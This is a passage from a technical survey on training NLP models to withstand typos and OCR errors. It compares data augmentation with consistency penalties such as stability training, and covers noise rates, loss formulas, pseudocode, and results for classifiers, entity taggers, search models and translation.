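The noise rate η is therefore roughly the number of edits per letter. A five-letter word stays intact with probability (1 − η/3)⁶(1 − 2η/3)⁵, which is 58% at η = 10%. The other 42% of five-letter words are altered, close to the 40% of tokens that Karpukhin and colleagues altered. The share rises to 68% at η = 20% and 83% at η = 30%.

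The matrix has no entry for swaps. The apparent swap in "Rievr" took a deletion and a matching insertion, and the chance of drawing both is about 1 in 23,000 at η = 10% with 26 letters. Anyone who wants swaps has to add them as a separate step. Karpukhin and colleagues lost little by leaving them out.

The matrix can also come from real errors. Namysl and colleagues aligned the output of text-scanning software with the true text, using the fewest single-character edits, and counted which characters replaced which. They used this matrix mainly for testing. Models trained on it did at most slightly better than models trained on the uniform one, so the training noise doesn't have to match the expected errors exactly.

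### How much noise

Namysl and colleagues assumed, without testing it on readers, that noise preserves labels up to a character error rate of about 20%. In their experiments, training noise rates of 10 to 30% gave the best accuracy, a range that extends somewhat past that limit. Scanning errors affected only about 9% of characters in their English test set, so training noise heavier than the test noise did no harm.

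Even with a limit on the average rate, a single edit can change the meaning of a short word or delete the word "a". *Char2Subword* (2020), which trains a module to build token embeddings from characters, misspells only vocabulary pieces longer than four characters and makes one edit at a time, so that one valid piece is less likely to turn into another. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a study of language models as judges of text, leaves words of fewer than three letters unchanged. It also makes sense to leave digits unchanged, as Yu and colleagues did.

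Noise rates from different papers are not comparable. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, a typo rate of 30% changes about 30% of eligible words, whereas η = 30% in the confusion matrix changes 83% of five-letter words. The MulTypo generator has its own scale. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) runs the generator at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and treats 0.7 as a stress test, because heavy noise may make key information unrecoverable. Before training, it helps to measure the share of altered words and read a few dozen noisy copies.

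### Comparing copies of different lengths

BERT's tokenizer splits "robustness" into "robust" and "ness". In an example from *Adv-BERT* (2020), typing an extra "s" changes the pieces to "robust", "ness" and "s". In the phrase "robustness matters", the third token is therefore "matters" in the clean copy and "s" in the noisy one. A position-by-position penalty would pull the vectors for those two tokens together and mismatch every token after them.

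The extra tokens can also push the end of a long text past BERT's limit of 512 tokens. At the 40% typo rate, where Tang and colleagues measured sequences about 30% longer, a review of 450 tokens would grow to about 585 and lose its ending, so the two copies would no longer contain the same text. Wang, Ruder and Neubig (2021) met this problem in *Multi-view Subword Regularization* when they trained a tagger on two different token splits of the same sentence. They computed the penalty only on the tags that both versions still contained. Shortening the clean text before adding noise also works.

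For tagging, the natural unit of comparison is the word. If the noise leaves spaces alone, both copies have the same number of words, and word i in one corresponds to word i in the other. Namysl and colleagues add up the KL divergence between the two label distributions of each word:

$$D(x, x') = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, i)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x', i)\big)$$

With a subword model, this comparison requires one vector per word. In a bidirectional encoder, it can be the first token's vector or the average over the word's tokens. In a left-to-right model, the last token's vector is the better choice because the earlier ones are computed without the rest of the word.

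In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data*, Lowell, Lipton and colleagues (2020) divide the summed penalty by the number of words. For a 20-word sentence, a penalty weight of 1 on the sum equals a weight of 20 on the average, so the label loss and the penalty should both be sums or both be averages.

A second option is to compare one vector for the whole text. *Noise-Robust Dense Retrieval via Contrastive Alignment Post Training* (Campos, Zhai and Magnani, 2023) does this for search queries, using the vector of a marker token that BERT places at the start of every text. Averaging all token vectors is also common, but a typo that splits a word into four tokens gives that word four times its normal share of the average. Averaging within each word first, and then across words, prevents this.

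Output matching in a classifier needs no alignment, and search models can use the same approach. Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, score the clean and the misspelled query against the same set of passages and turn each list of scores into a probability distribution. The passages serve as the classes, and the penalty compares the two distributions.

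In translation, the noise affects only the source sentence, and both copies share one correct translation y of T tokens. During training the decoder, the part of the model that writes the output, receives the correct preceding tokens at each step. Its distributions therefore line up:

$$D(x, x') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x', y_{<t})\big)$$

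The same formula works for a language model if the typos are in the prompt and both copies share a reference answer. Without a shared answer, the two responses can differ in length. PPCL, a method that *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) uses as a baseline, averages the output distribution over all tokens of each response and takes the JS divergence of the two averages. This avoids having to align the responses, but it ignores word order. If the model confidently writes "dog bites man" for one copy and "man bites dog" for the other, the averages are identical and the penalty is zero.

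Two other approaches transfer less well to typos. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) trains one model to imitate another that has a different tokenizer, by matching the probabilities of whole chunks of text and, optionally, the hidden states of aligned tokens. Only the hidden-state matching suits typos, because a misspelled chunk should be less probable than the correct one. *Consistency Training with Virtual Adversarial Discrete Perturbation* (Park, Kim and Kang, 2021) replaces single tokens with other single tokens, chosen to disturb the prediction as much as possible. This keeps the lengths equal, but a typo rarely replaces one token with exactly one other.

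### Penalty weight and label terms

Namysl and colleagues tested several weights on English news text, applying them to the label loss on the noisy copy in their augmentation runs and to the KL penalty in their stability runs. Values from 0.5 to 2.0 worked best for both, and 5.0 lowered accuracy on clean text. Because the same range suited both losses, it may depend more on how much total influence noisy text should have than on any property of the penalty. They kept the pretrained embeddings frozen and trained a small network on top, so the range could shift when training updates the whole model. They did not test the two losses together.

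Other work has used similar values. Lowell and colleagues used a weight of 1 and found that varying it had little effect on the results when they had plenty of unlabeled text. Wang, Ruder and Neubig found that 0.2 to 0.6 worked reasonably well, but their formula halves both label losses, so the equivalent range in the combined formula is 0.4 to 1.2. These values support starting at λ = 1 for KL between outputs. Namysl and colleagues used the average of the scores on clean and noisy development data to decide when to stop training, and the same average is a sensible way to choose λ.

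Wang, Ruder and Neubig also tested the combined loss with each term removed. They fine-tuned a multilingual BERT on English and tested it on other languages. The average score over five tasks was 68.8 with all three terms and 68.2 without the penalty. It fell to 67.7 without the label loss on the unusual split, which amounts to stability training, and to 52.8 without the label loss on the standard split. Most of the drop to 52.8 came from question answering, probably because the model had learned to locate answers only in unusually split text. These results favor keeping both label losses. But the two copies had the same letters, so the experiment tested broken tokens and not missing or wrong letters.

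Some methods also divide the clean prediction's logits by a temperature τ before using the prediction as a target. A clean prediction of (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.75, 0.25) at τ = 2 and (0.996, 0.004) at τ = 0.4. Wang, Ruder and Neubig found τ = 2 slightly better for their largest model on question answering, where there are many possible outputs, and left τ at 1 elsewhere. Lower temperatures make the target resemble a hard label, which removes some of the information that distinguishes the penalty from augmentation.

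### How many noisy copies

Tasawong and colleagues varied the number of misspelled copies of each search query from 1 to 60. They measured MRR@10, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage and counts zero if none is in the top ten.

| Noisy copies per query | 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRR@10, misspelled queries | .251 | .258 | .260 | .260 | .260 |
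| MRR@10, clean queries | .334 | .334 | .335 | .336 | .332 |
| Training time on one GPU (hours) | 18 | 20 | 23 | 31 | 39 |

Ten copies brought most of the gain, and the score on misspelled queries stopped rising at twenty. In *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2024) retrained with the same method and got nearly the same curve, with scores of .251 for one copy, .258 for ten and .259 for forty. They note that using several copies at once takes more GPU memory.

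Extra copies add unusually little computation in search, presumably because queries are short and the model encodes the much longer passages only once per step. In a classifier, each noisy copy is as long as the original, so ten copies would take eleven passes through the model, compared with two for a single copy. One copy with new typos at every step is therefore the better default for classifiers. Both studies varied the number of copies only in models trained with a penalty, so they do not show whether plain augmentation would have benefited as much from extra copies.

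### Which predictions the penalty can change

Tasawong and colleagues put a stop-gradient on the clean query's scores "to stabilize training". Their ablation tests the loss terms but not the stop-gradient, so it does not show how much the stop-gradient helped. Namysl and colleagues and Wang, Ruder and Neubig include no stop-gradient in their formulas. Without one, the penalty's gradient can make the clean prediction less confident, which is a reason to use it. If the clean predictions are overconfident, a run without the stop-gradient is worth trying.

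During training, dropout randomly switches off different parts of the network in each of the two passes, so the penalty is above zero even when the noise has changed nothing. At η = 10%, the noise leaves a query of three five-letter words intact 19% of the time. A control run with two identical clean copies would show how much of any gain comes from dropout alone.

The penalty uses the model's clean prediction as its target, so that prediction needs to be good, which favors starting from a model that has already learned the task. Namysl and colleagues suggest fine-tuning such a model for a few epochs to save time, but they did not test this. Campos and colleagues tested it with search models. Their method pulls the vector of a noisy query toward that of its clean original and pushes it away from those of other queries. They applied it either to a finished search model or to BERT before search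 training. The table gives the relative loss of accuracy on misspelled queries, where a query counts as correct if the top 20 passages include a relevant one.

| Relative loss from typos (%) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise training | 15.0 | 8.4 | 41.7 |
| Augmentation | 5.2 | 7.7 | 44.0 |
| Alignment before search training | 15.7 | 14.6 | 55.6 |
| Alignment after search training | 5.3 | 3.4 | 24.6 |

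Alignment before search training gave worse results than no training on noise on all three data sets. Campos and colleagues suspect that the model forgets the noise and also learns relevance less well. But the early alignment used queries from a different source, so the order of training was not the only difference. The augmentation baseline on MS MARCO also looks weak, since Tasawong and colleagues found a clear benefit from augmentation on the same data.

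### Text without labels

A consistency penalty does not need a label, so it can use text that nobody has annotated. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, add up the label loss on a small labeled batch and the penalty on a larger unlabeled one:

$$L = \sum_{(x,\,y)\ \text{labeled}} \ell(x, y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{u\ \text{unlabeled}} D(u, u')$$

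"Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training" holds the clean side fixed and sets λ, the weight on the consistency loss, to 1 in most experiments. For film reviews, it uses back-translation as the noise, which paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back. With 20 labeled reviews and a large unlabeled collection, the classifier had an error rate of 4.20%, lower than the best earlier model's, which had trained on 25,000 labeled reviews.

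Typos are unlikely to produce the same effect, because they rarely connect one review to another. Xie and colleagues' theory shows how much this matters. A label spreads to every text that the noise connects to it, directly or through other texts. With k connected groups of equal size and m labeled examples, the chance that a new text belongs to a group with no label is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^m$$

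If paraphrasing connected all positive reviews into one group and all negative reviews into another, the number of groups, k, would be 2. With 20 labeled reviews, the chance that a random review belongs to a group with no label would be about one in a million. If typos left 25,000 reviews each in its own group, that chance would be 99.9% with the same 20 labels.

A model already trained for a task can learn from unlabeled text to give the same answer when the spelling is wrong. Campos and colleagues provide evidence for this with an alignment loss that uses only clean queries and altered versions of them, including some with character-level typos, and no labels for which passages are relevant. When they aligned a TriviaQA model on unrelated web search queries, it did nearly as well on altered queries as after alignment on TriviaQA's own. However, it did worse than the unaligned model when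 they counted the top 200 passages.

When Campos and colleagues trained without labels, using only the loss that groups noisy and clean queries, ranking accuracy collapsed because the query vectors drifted away from the stored document vectors. They prevented this by adding a penalty on the distance between each clean query's new vector and its vector from a frozen copy of the original model. Even with this penalty, alignment lowered accuracy on clean queries by 2.5%, while augmentation did not lower it.

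Plain augmentation can use unlabeled text only by treating the model's top class for the clean copy as the label for the noisy copy. The consistency penalty uses the whole predicted distribution, which Park and colleagues describe as a richer training signal than a single label. Tests of the value of unlabeled text should include plain augmentation with these predicted labels as a baseline.

Lowell and colleagues tested how much of the benefit depends on unlabeled text. On four classification tasks with ten labeled examples per class, they applied the penalty to the labeled texts alone, using random word replacement or back-translation as noise. Where the method helped, this gave 20 to 48% of the improvement from the full unlabeled set. The baseline had no augmentation, so the gain may come from training on altered text rather than from the penalty itself.

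### Cost and pseudocode

A forward pass computes the model's predictions, and a backward pass computes the gradients, at roughly twice the cost.

| Training loss | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Label loss on the clean copy only | 1 | 1 |
| Plain augmentation | 2 | 2 |
| Stability training | 2 | 2 |
| Combined training | 2 | 2 |
| Penalty on unlabeled text, with stop-gradient | 2 | 1 |

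All three formulas take about twice as much computation as ordinary training, and Wang, Ruder and Neubig report the same factor for theirs. The penalty itself adds almost nothing, because it reuses predictions already computed for the label losses. Augmentation that replaces each text with a single noisy version needs only one pass, so a penalty run compared with it uses twice the computation.

On labeled text, a stop-gradient saves memory because the program can finish the forward and backward passes for the clean copy, keep only the predicted probabilities, and then process the noisy copy. It doesn't save time, since the clean label loss still needs a backward pass.

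Freezing part of the system can save much more time. Campos and colleagues changed only the query encoder, so the stored document vectors remained valid. Alignment on Natural Questions took one hour on one GPU, while augmentation took about 50 hours, including a day to rebuild the document index.

The pseudocode below shows one step for a classifier:

```
x_noisy = add_typos(x, eta)                  # new typos at every step
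z_clean = model(tokenize(x))                 # logits
z_noisy = model(tokenize(x_noisy))

loss_clean = cross_entropy(z_clean, y)
loss_noisy = cross_entropy(z_noisy, y)

p = stop_gradient(softmax(z_clean))
log_p = stop_gradient(log_softmax(z_clean))
log_q = log_softmax(z_noisy)
penalty = mean over texts of sum over classes of p * (log_p - log_q)

loss = loss_clean + a * loss_noisy + lam * penalty
update the weights with the gradient of loss
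```

The same code can run the method and its controls. Setting a = 1 and lam = 0 gives plain augmentation, a = 0 and lam > 0 gives stability training, and a = 1 and lam > 0 gives combined training. Writing out the KL sum avoids a common mistake in PyTorch, whose built-in KL function by default divides by the number of classes as well as the number of texts. With 100 classes, this makes the penalty 100 times weaker than intended.

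## Training a classifier or an entity tagger

Most published experiments compare plain augmentation with stability training, two methods that differ in both the label term and the penalty. A few add the penalty to augmentation and keep the label term unchanged. Both kinds of comparison exist for classifiers, which give one label to a whole text, and for entity taggers, which label every word.

### Stability training against augmentation

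Namysl and colleagues ran a broad comparison on named-entity recognition, the task of tagging names in text. Typos matter a great deal in this task because a name is often a single word. In one test sentence, a misspelling turned "Brazil" into "Brazland". The tagger trained on clean text labeled it a person, while the one trained with noise still labeled it a place.

They used one English and two German data sets. For English they tried four ways of turning words into vectors: BERT, ELMo (an earlier language model), GloVe (a fixed list of word vectors) with learned character vectors, and GloVe with FLAIR, a language model that processes text letter by letter. For each German set they tried two, with word vectors trained on Wikipedia in place of GloVe. This gave eight pairs of model and data set.

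They trained a BiLSTM-CRF on top of the pretrained vectors. Its recurrent network reads the sentence in both directions, and its last layer, a conditional random field, picks the most likely sequence of tags for the whole sentence. Because the pretrained vectors stayed fixed, noise training could teach the upper layers to interpret damaged vectors but could not repair the vectors themselves.

Both methods used a weight of 1.0 and synthetic typos at η = 10%. Each test set came in three noisy versions. One had errors drawn from a confusion matrix for optical character recognition (OCR). The other two replaced words with entries from lists of human misspellings. In English, the OCR errors changed about a third of the words and the misspellings about half.

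The table gives F1 scores on the OCR errors. F1 combines precision, the share of marked names that are correct, with recall, the share of true names that the tagger finds. The last column shows augmentation's average lead over stability training across all three noisy versions.

| Data and word vectors | Clean training only | Augmentation | Stability training | Average lead of augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
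| English, FLAIR + GloVe | 76.44 | 84.79 | 84.39 | 0.62 |
| English, BERT | 68.23 | 79.34 | 78.22 | 0.93 |
| English, ELMo | 72.90 | 84.09 | 83.86 | 0.37 |
| English, GloVe + characters | 71.15 | 81.09 | 80.33 | 0.84 |
| German CoNLL, FLAIR + Wikipedia | 66.93 | 75.90 | 75.08 | 0.45 |
| German CoNLL, Wikipedia + characters | 59.15 | 67.67 | 67.72 | 0.22 |
| GermEval, FLAIR + Wikipedia | 58.64 | 72.02 | 70.15 | 2.34 |
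| GermEval, Wikipedia + characters | 52.48 | 63.74 | 62.29 | 2.44 |

Augmentation beat stability training in 20 of the 24 comparisons on noisy text, but by less than two points in 16 of those 20. On average, augmentation raised F1 on noisy text by 8.3 points and stability training by 7.3. On clean text, augmentation scored 0.2 points higher than taggers trained with neither method, while stability training scored 0.15 points lower.

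Many of the individual gaps are no larger than the spread between repeats. Namysl and colleagues repeated each noisy test five times, but the clean scores have no spread, so the repeats probably drew new test errors without retraining the model. The 24 comparisons come from only eight pairs of trained models, though augmentation had the higher average on noisy text in all eight.

Augmentation's lead should be small, because a KL penalty nearly duplicates the label loss on words the tagger has already learned. Wrong predictions on clean text may explain part of the lead, but clean accuracy does not predict its size very well. On GermEval, the FLAIR tagger scored 85.05 on clean text before noise training, and augmentation led by 2.34. On German CoNLL, the character-based tagger scored only 82.20, yet augmentation led by just 0.22.

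The final layer, a conditional random field, may put stability training at a further disadvantage. The penalty compares probability distributions computed separately for each word from its logits. It does not cover the layer's learned scores for which tag may follow which. With augmentation, the label loss on noisy text trains the whole system, including these scores. A tagger that predicts each word's label independently would not have this mismatch.

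Namysl and colleagues describe their settings as "rather arbitrary". They swept the weights only for the English FLAIR tagger, so a tuned penalty might do better elsewhere. They suggest combining the two losses. In their error analysis, stability training did slightly better on place names and augmentation on organizations, which weakly suggests that models learn somewhat different things from the two losses.

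### Better noise and better word vectors

Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021), in *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, kept the two losses and changed the noise. Their confusion matrix had altered each letter independently, so most sentences had a similar share of errors. In real OCR output, some passages are perfect and others barely legible.

To imitate this, they rendered 10 million clean sentences as images in 90 fonts, distorted the images and ran OCR software on them. They then trained a translation model to turn the clean text into the erroneous text. One version of this generator translates whole sentences and another translates single words. For testing, they ran OCR on rendered test sentences, so the errors came from actual OCR output and no longer from a matrix. They also added part-of-speech tagging as a second task and trained every tagger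 five times from different starting weights.

The table shows results for sentences read from distorted images with added pixel noise, using the word-level generator.

| Training | Names (F1) | Parts of speech (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 84.71 | 86.97 |
| Augmentation, confusion matrix | 88.62 | 92.12 |
| Stability training, confusion matrix | 87.58 | 91.93 |
| Augmentation, learned generator | 89.39 | 93.65 |
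| Stability training, learned generator | 88.24 | 93.34 |

Augmentation again ranked higher, this time winning all 24 noisy comparisons, as many as in the earlier study. The comparisons covered three noise generators, four scanned test sets and two tasks. Augmentation's average lead was 0.8 points for names and 0.2 for parts of speech. This study is better evidence than the earlier one that the advantage is small but real, because it retrained the models.

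For parts of speech, the choice of noise mattered more than the choice of loss. Stability training with the learned generator beat augmentation with the confusion matrix by 1.2 points. This also qualifies the earlier finding that realistic training noise brings little benefit, which was based on a confusion matrix. Such a matrix reproduces how often each error occurs but not how unevenly it is distributed. The benefit depended on how well the noise matched the test errors, and was much smaller for scans read by an older version of the OCR software. There is little reason to build an OCR generator if the expected errors are typing errors. On human misspellings in English news, augmentation scored 90.82 with the confusion matrix and 90.92 with the learned generator, while stability training scored 90.30 and 90.19.

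The fixed word vectors limited both augmentation and stability training. When Namysl and colleagues retrained FLAIR on text with OCR errors, a tagger with no noise training of its own scored 88.17 on the distorted scans, about the same as the 88.01 from augmentation with uniform synthetic noise and the original vectors. Combining the retrained vectors with noise training gave 90.12 for augmentation and 89.32 for stability training. On clean text, the retrained vectors lowered the score of the tagger without noise training by about half a point.

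They also tested spelling correction, and gave the correctors an unfair advantage by adding every word in the test set to their dictionaries. The better corrector still scored only 85.80 for names on the distorted scans, well below either form of noise training.

### Typos in requests to a dialogue system

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) added representation matching to the comparison in *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training*. Their task was slot filling, or marking the details in a request, such as a hotel's area or a train's destination. They trained on about 61,000 clean requests and tested on versions that crowd workers had rewritten with typos, speech-recognition errors or different wording.

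The model was again a BiLSTM with a conditional random field, and the training typos followed the procedure of Namysl and colleagues. The training loss was the label loss on the clean copy plus one of three terms, given a weight of 1.0: the label loss on the noisy copy, the KL divergence between the two copies' outputs, or the mean squared difference between their hidden vectors. The last two are forms of stability training.

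| F1 after training with typos | Clean | Typos | Speech errors | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added term | 95.8 | 64.3 | 82.1 | 88.1 |
| Label loss on noisy copy | 96.0 | 76.3 | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Output matching | 96.2 | 73.7 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| Representation matching | 95.9 | 71.9 | 83.1 | 89.2 |

On typos, augmentation scored 2.6 points higher than output matching and 4.4 points higher than representation matching, averaged over three training runs. The ranking was the same when the training noise replaced words with similar-sounding ones.

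Liu and colleagues noticed that both penalties were much smaller than the label loss, and they suggest that carefully tuning the weights might help. Tuning is most plausibly useful for the squared difference, which has no natural weight. A low value alone doesn't show that the weight was too low, because a penalty also becomes small when training has reduced the difference it measures.

The penalties did better on paraphrases, where augmentation scored slightly below the untreated model. Stability training may tie the model less closely to the kind of noise it was trained on. But the differences are only about a point, and they matter little for a study of typos. Changing the word vectors did not solve the problem either. With BERT, augmentation raised the score on typos from 67.6 to 78.0, still 18 points below its score on clean requests.

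### Adding the penalty to augmentation

In all of these comparisons, the penalty replaced the label on the noisy copy. Combined training keeps both, and the penalty still has some disagreement to reduce. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measured this disagreement in language models as the JS divergence between their outputs on clean text and on text with character noise. Further training on noisy text, with no penalty, reduced the average divergence from 0.30 to 0.17. Augmentation alone therefore produced much of the agreement that a penalty aims for, as its implicit penalty would suggest. These measurements don't establish whether removing the remaining disagreement would also raise accuracy.

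Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) provide the clearest test in *Joint Character-Level Word Embedding and Adversarial Stability Training to Defend Adversarial Text*. Their classifier builds each word's vector from its letters, using either a convolutional or a recurrent network, and a separate recurrent network then reads the word vectors. A misspelled word therefore still gets an informative vector, whereas an ordinary word-level model would replace it with a generic "unknown" symbol.

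In every pass, each word received one random swap, substitution, deletion or insertion. The loss had three terms, each with weight 1.0: the label loss on the clean copy, the label loss on the noisy copy, and the mean squared difference between the vectors of each word and its misspelling. This is combined training with representation matching, applied word by word.

They then removed terms one at a time on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories. One noisy test replaced words with recorded human misspellings. The other was an attack that used the classifier's gradients to find the most influential words and misspelled them in order of importance, with up to 30 letter edits per article. The articles average 47 words.

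| Accuracy (%) on AG News | Clean | Attack | Human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level model, no noise | 92.22 | 53.41 | 82.50 |
| Character-based model, no noise | 91.96 | 70.99 | 87.88 |
| + penalty only | 91.70 | 76.04 | 88.25 |
| + label loss on noisy copy only | 91.88 | 84.44 | 89.39 |
| + both | 92.24 | 84.34 | 89.45 |

On its own, the penalty raised accuracy under attack by 5.1 points, while the label loss on noisy text raised it by 13.5. Adding the penalty to that label loss changed accuracy by −0.10 points under attack and +0.06 on human misspellings, or about eight and five of the 7,600 test articles. Accuracy on clean text rose by 0.36 points, or about 27 articles. All three differences could be chance, as the table appears to show single runs.

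In this ablation, nearly all the benefit comes from the character-based vectors and ordinary augmentation, although the paper's title emphasizes "adversarial stability training". The full method did well on five data sets. With the recurrent version of the word-building network, it lost an average of 5.2% of its accuracy on human misspellings, compared with 14.7% for a word-level model given spell-checked text. Those comparisons don't include an augmented model without the penalty, so they don't show whether the penalty helped.

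This penalty compares every word in isolation, whether or not the word matters to the article's category, so a different penalty might have helped more. Liu and colleagues varied the two noisy-text weights between 0 and 2. Accuracy under attack was highest with a label weight of 1 and a penalty weight of 2, but they chose 1 for both because that gave the best accuracy on clean text. The ablation is therefore strong evidence against this penalty at a weight of 1, but weaker evidence against output matching in general.

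### A larger gain on handwritten essays

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation*, report a much larger benefit. They fine-tuned Chinese versions of BERT and RoBERTa to detect metaphor, personification and parallelism in sentences from primary school essays. For the noisy tests, more than 20 people copied the sentences by hand, and two commercial OCR systems read photographs of the copies, with error rates of 3.4% and 6.1%.

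The training noise came from three methods. The first used a confusion matrix to replace, insert or delete tokens at the rates seen in real OCR output. The second used a translation model, trained on 40,000 pairs of correct and misread sentences, to produce errors that span several characters. The third was an attack that found the tokens with the most influence on the prediction and replaced them with likely misreadings. In Chinese, a single written character usually carries meaning and forms its own token, so this noise differs from an English typo that breaks one word into several tokens.

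Their loss divides a fixed total weight between the label and the penalty:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)\, D_{\cos}$$

D_cos is the cosine distance between the model's outputs on the clean and noisy copies of a text. The label loss covers both copies, so α = 1 is plain augmentation. Setting α = 0.5 gives D_cos the same weight as the label loss.

Hard-example mining then selects which noisy copies to use. In each round of training, the method runs the model on all the pairs, ranks them by the cosine distance between the model's internal vectors for the two texts in each pair, and keeps only the pairs with the largest distance. It trains the model on these pairs and the clean data, then repeats the ranking in the next round because different pairs may be hard by then.

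Xu and colleagues compared the full method with and without the penalty. For metaphors, the penalty raised F1 by 4.1 points on the noisier transcripts and by 2.3 on the cleaner ones. Taken alone, that is the best result for a penalty in this group of studies. The other scores on the noisier transcripts make it harder to interpret:

| Metaphor detection with BERT, noisier transcripts | F1 |
|---|---|
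| Clean training only | 83.8 |
| All three noise sources, no mining, no penalty | 85.2 |
| Noise and mining, no penalty (implied) | about 83 |
| Noise, mining and penalty | 87.1 |

Without the penalty, the mined model did no better than a model that had never seen noise, and worse than simple augmentation. Much of the 4.1-point gain may therefore come from undoing damage that mining caused. Mining concentrates training on pairs with very different internal vectors, and the noise may have destroyed the meaning in such pairs.

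A fairer measure is the 1.9-point lead over simple augmentation, but that lead includes the effect of mining and rests on few sentences. The precision and recall figures imply that the full method found 135 of the 156 metaphors in the test set and simple augmentation found 130, with 19 false alarms each. The other two tasks have only 64 and 48 positive sentences. Still, the full method beat simple augmentation on all three tasks and both OCR systems, by about two points on average, so the combination probably helps.

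It is unclear how much the penalty contributes. Xu and colleagues credit mining with gains of 2.0 points for metaphor and 3.4 for parallelism on the noisier transcripts. Apart from rounding, these gains equal the full method's leads over simple augmentation, which uses neither mining nor the penalty. Either the penalty adds nothing without mining, or their run "without mining" also left out the penalty.

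Their choice of distance also works against mining in one respect. The film review from earlier has a clean prediction of (0.9, 0.1). If the cosine distance applies to probabilities, it pushes the true class's noisy logit by 0.21 when the noisy prediction is (0.6, 0.4), but by only 0.01 when typos have flipped the prediction to (0.01, 0.99). KL(p‖q) pushes it by 0.30 in the first case and 0.89 in the second. With cosine distance, the label loss would therefore provide nearly all the training signal on the examples that noise disturbs most. A run with KL and no mining would make the study more informative.

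### Recent classification work

Few classification studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to compare an output-matching penalty directly with augmentation under typos. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt the penalty as a defense. The penalty depends on the altered samples used in training, which limits its effect on new attacks, and its strength is hard to set, because too much may harm clean accuracy and too little brings few benefits. Augmentation also depends on its samples, so only the second problem counts specifically against the penalty. Augmentation has a weight on its noisy loss too, so even this difference is one of degree.

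Most of the evidence comes from older designs, with frozen word vectors or small networks trained from scratch. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained encoders, but on Chinese OCR errors. The closest test on a subword encoder is by Wang, Ruder and Neubig, who used altered token splits instead of typos and found that the consistency penalty added 0.6 points. A reasonable guess for a modern English classifier on text with typos is therefore a gain of a fraction of a point.

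### Choosing noise that the model finds difficult

Random typos often leave the model's prediction unchanged, which gives the consistency penalty almost nothing to correct. Park and colleagues therefore search for the edit that most changes the current model's prediction, then penalize the change in prediction. Their edits replace whole tokens, not letters, and they did not test on typos.

The search uses the gradient of the penalty with respect to each token's embedding, which gives the direction in which a small change would increase the disagreement. At the start, the two copies are identical, so the disagreement is at its minimum of zero and the gradient is also zero. Park and colleagues avoid this by sharpening the clean prediction. At a temperature of 0.5, a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) becomes a target of (0.988, 0.012). The prediction for the unaltered text then differs from the target,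 so the gradient is no longer zero.

The method then takes these steps:

1. Select a quarter of the tokens at random.
2. For each one, ask a masked language model, which predicts missing words from their context, for the ten most likely tokens at that position.
3. Replace the token with the candidate whose embedding lies furthest in the direction of the gradient.
4. Train the model to give the altered text the same prediction as the sharpened clean one.

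The language model in step 2 is meant to preserve the meaning, but a word can fit the context and still change the correct label. For example, "bad" is a likely replacement for "good" in "the food was good".

Park and colleagues tested the method mainly with few labels and a lot of unlabeled text. On AG News with ten labeled articles per category, BERT alone reached 79.4%. The penalty raised this to 86.2% with the gradient search for difficult noise, and to 83.8% with tokens picked at random from the same ten candidates. With 2,500 labels per category, BERT alone reached 91.6%, compared with 92.3% with the gradient search and 91.8% with random picks. The search's advantage over random picks thus fell from 2.4 points with ten labels per category to 0.5 with 2,500.

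The method raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 49.7% to 57.4% on a fully labeled task, judging whether one sentence follows from another in examples written to fool models. A rival penalty that adds small continuous noise to the embeddings reached 57.1%. None of these experiments tried augmentation, which would train on the altered copies with their labels. They therefore show that well-chosen noise helps a penalty, but not whether it would help augmentation as much.

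The gradient search does not apply directly to typos, because a typo rarely replaces one token with exactly one other. A simpler version would generate several misspelled copies of each text, run the model on all of them and train on the one whose prediction differs most from the clean text's. With five copies, this adds five forward passes to a training step that otherwise takes about as much compute as six, so training takes almost twice as long. The noise also needs a stricter limit than it does with random typos, because searching for the largest change in prediction tends to select edits that change the meaning, such as "not" to "now". The selected copies can be used with either a label loss or a consistency penalty, so any comparison between augmentation and consistency training should use the same difficult typos for both.

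## Training a translation system

A translation model makes a prediction for every word it writes, rather than one per text as a classifier does. It computes these predictions from an internal representation of the source sentence, so a consistency penalty can compare either the representations or the predictions for the clean and misspelled versions. Researchers have tried both, though mostly with noise other than typos.

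### What the penalty can compare

Most translation systems in these studies have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source sentence into a sequence of vectors, one per token, called encoder states. The decoder generates the translation one token at a time, using the encoder states and the tokens already generated to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

Matching the encoder states is a form of representation matching. It has the usual problem that a typo can change the number of tokens, and therefore the number of states.

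Matching the decoder's predictions avoids this problem because both copies share the same reference translation during training. For example, a typo might turn "Zug" into "Zgu" in the German sentence "Ich habe den Zug verpasst", whose reference translation is "I missed the train". At the first three positions, the decoder probably predicts "I", "missed" and "the" for both copies, so the penalty is small. At the fourth, it gives "train" a high probability for the clean copy, but for the noisy copy it may divide the probability among "train", "bus" and "flight". Most of the penalty comes from this position, where the translation depends on the misspelled word.

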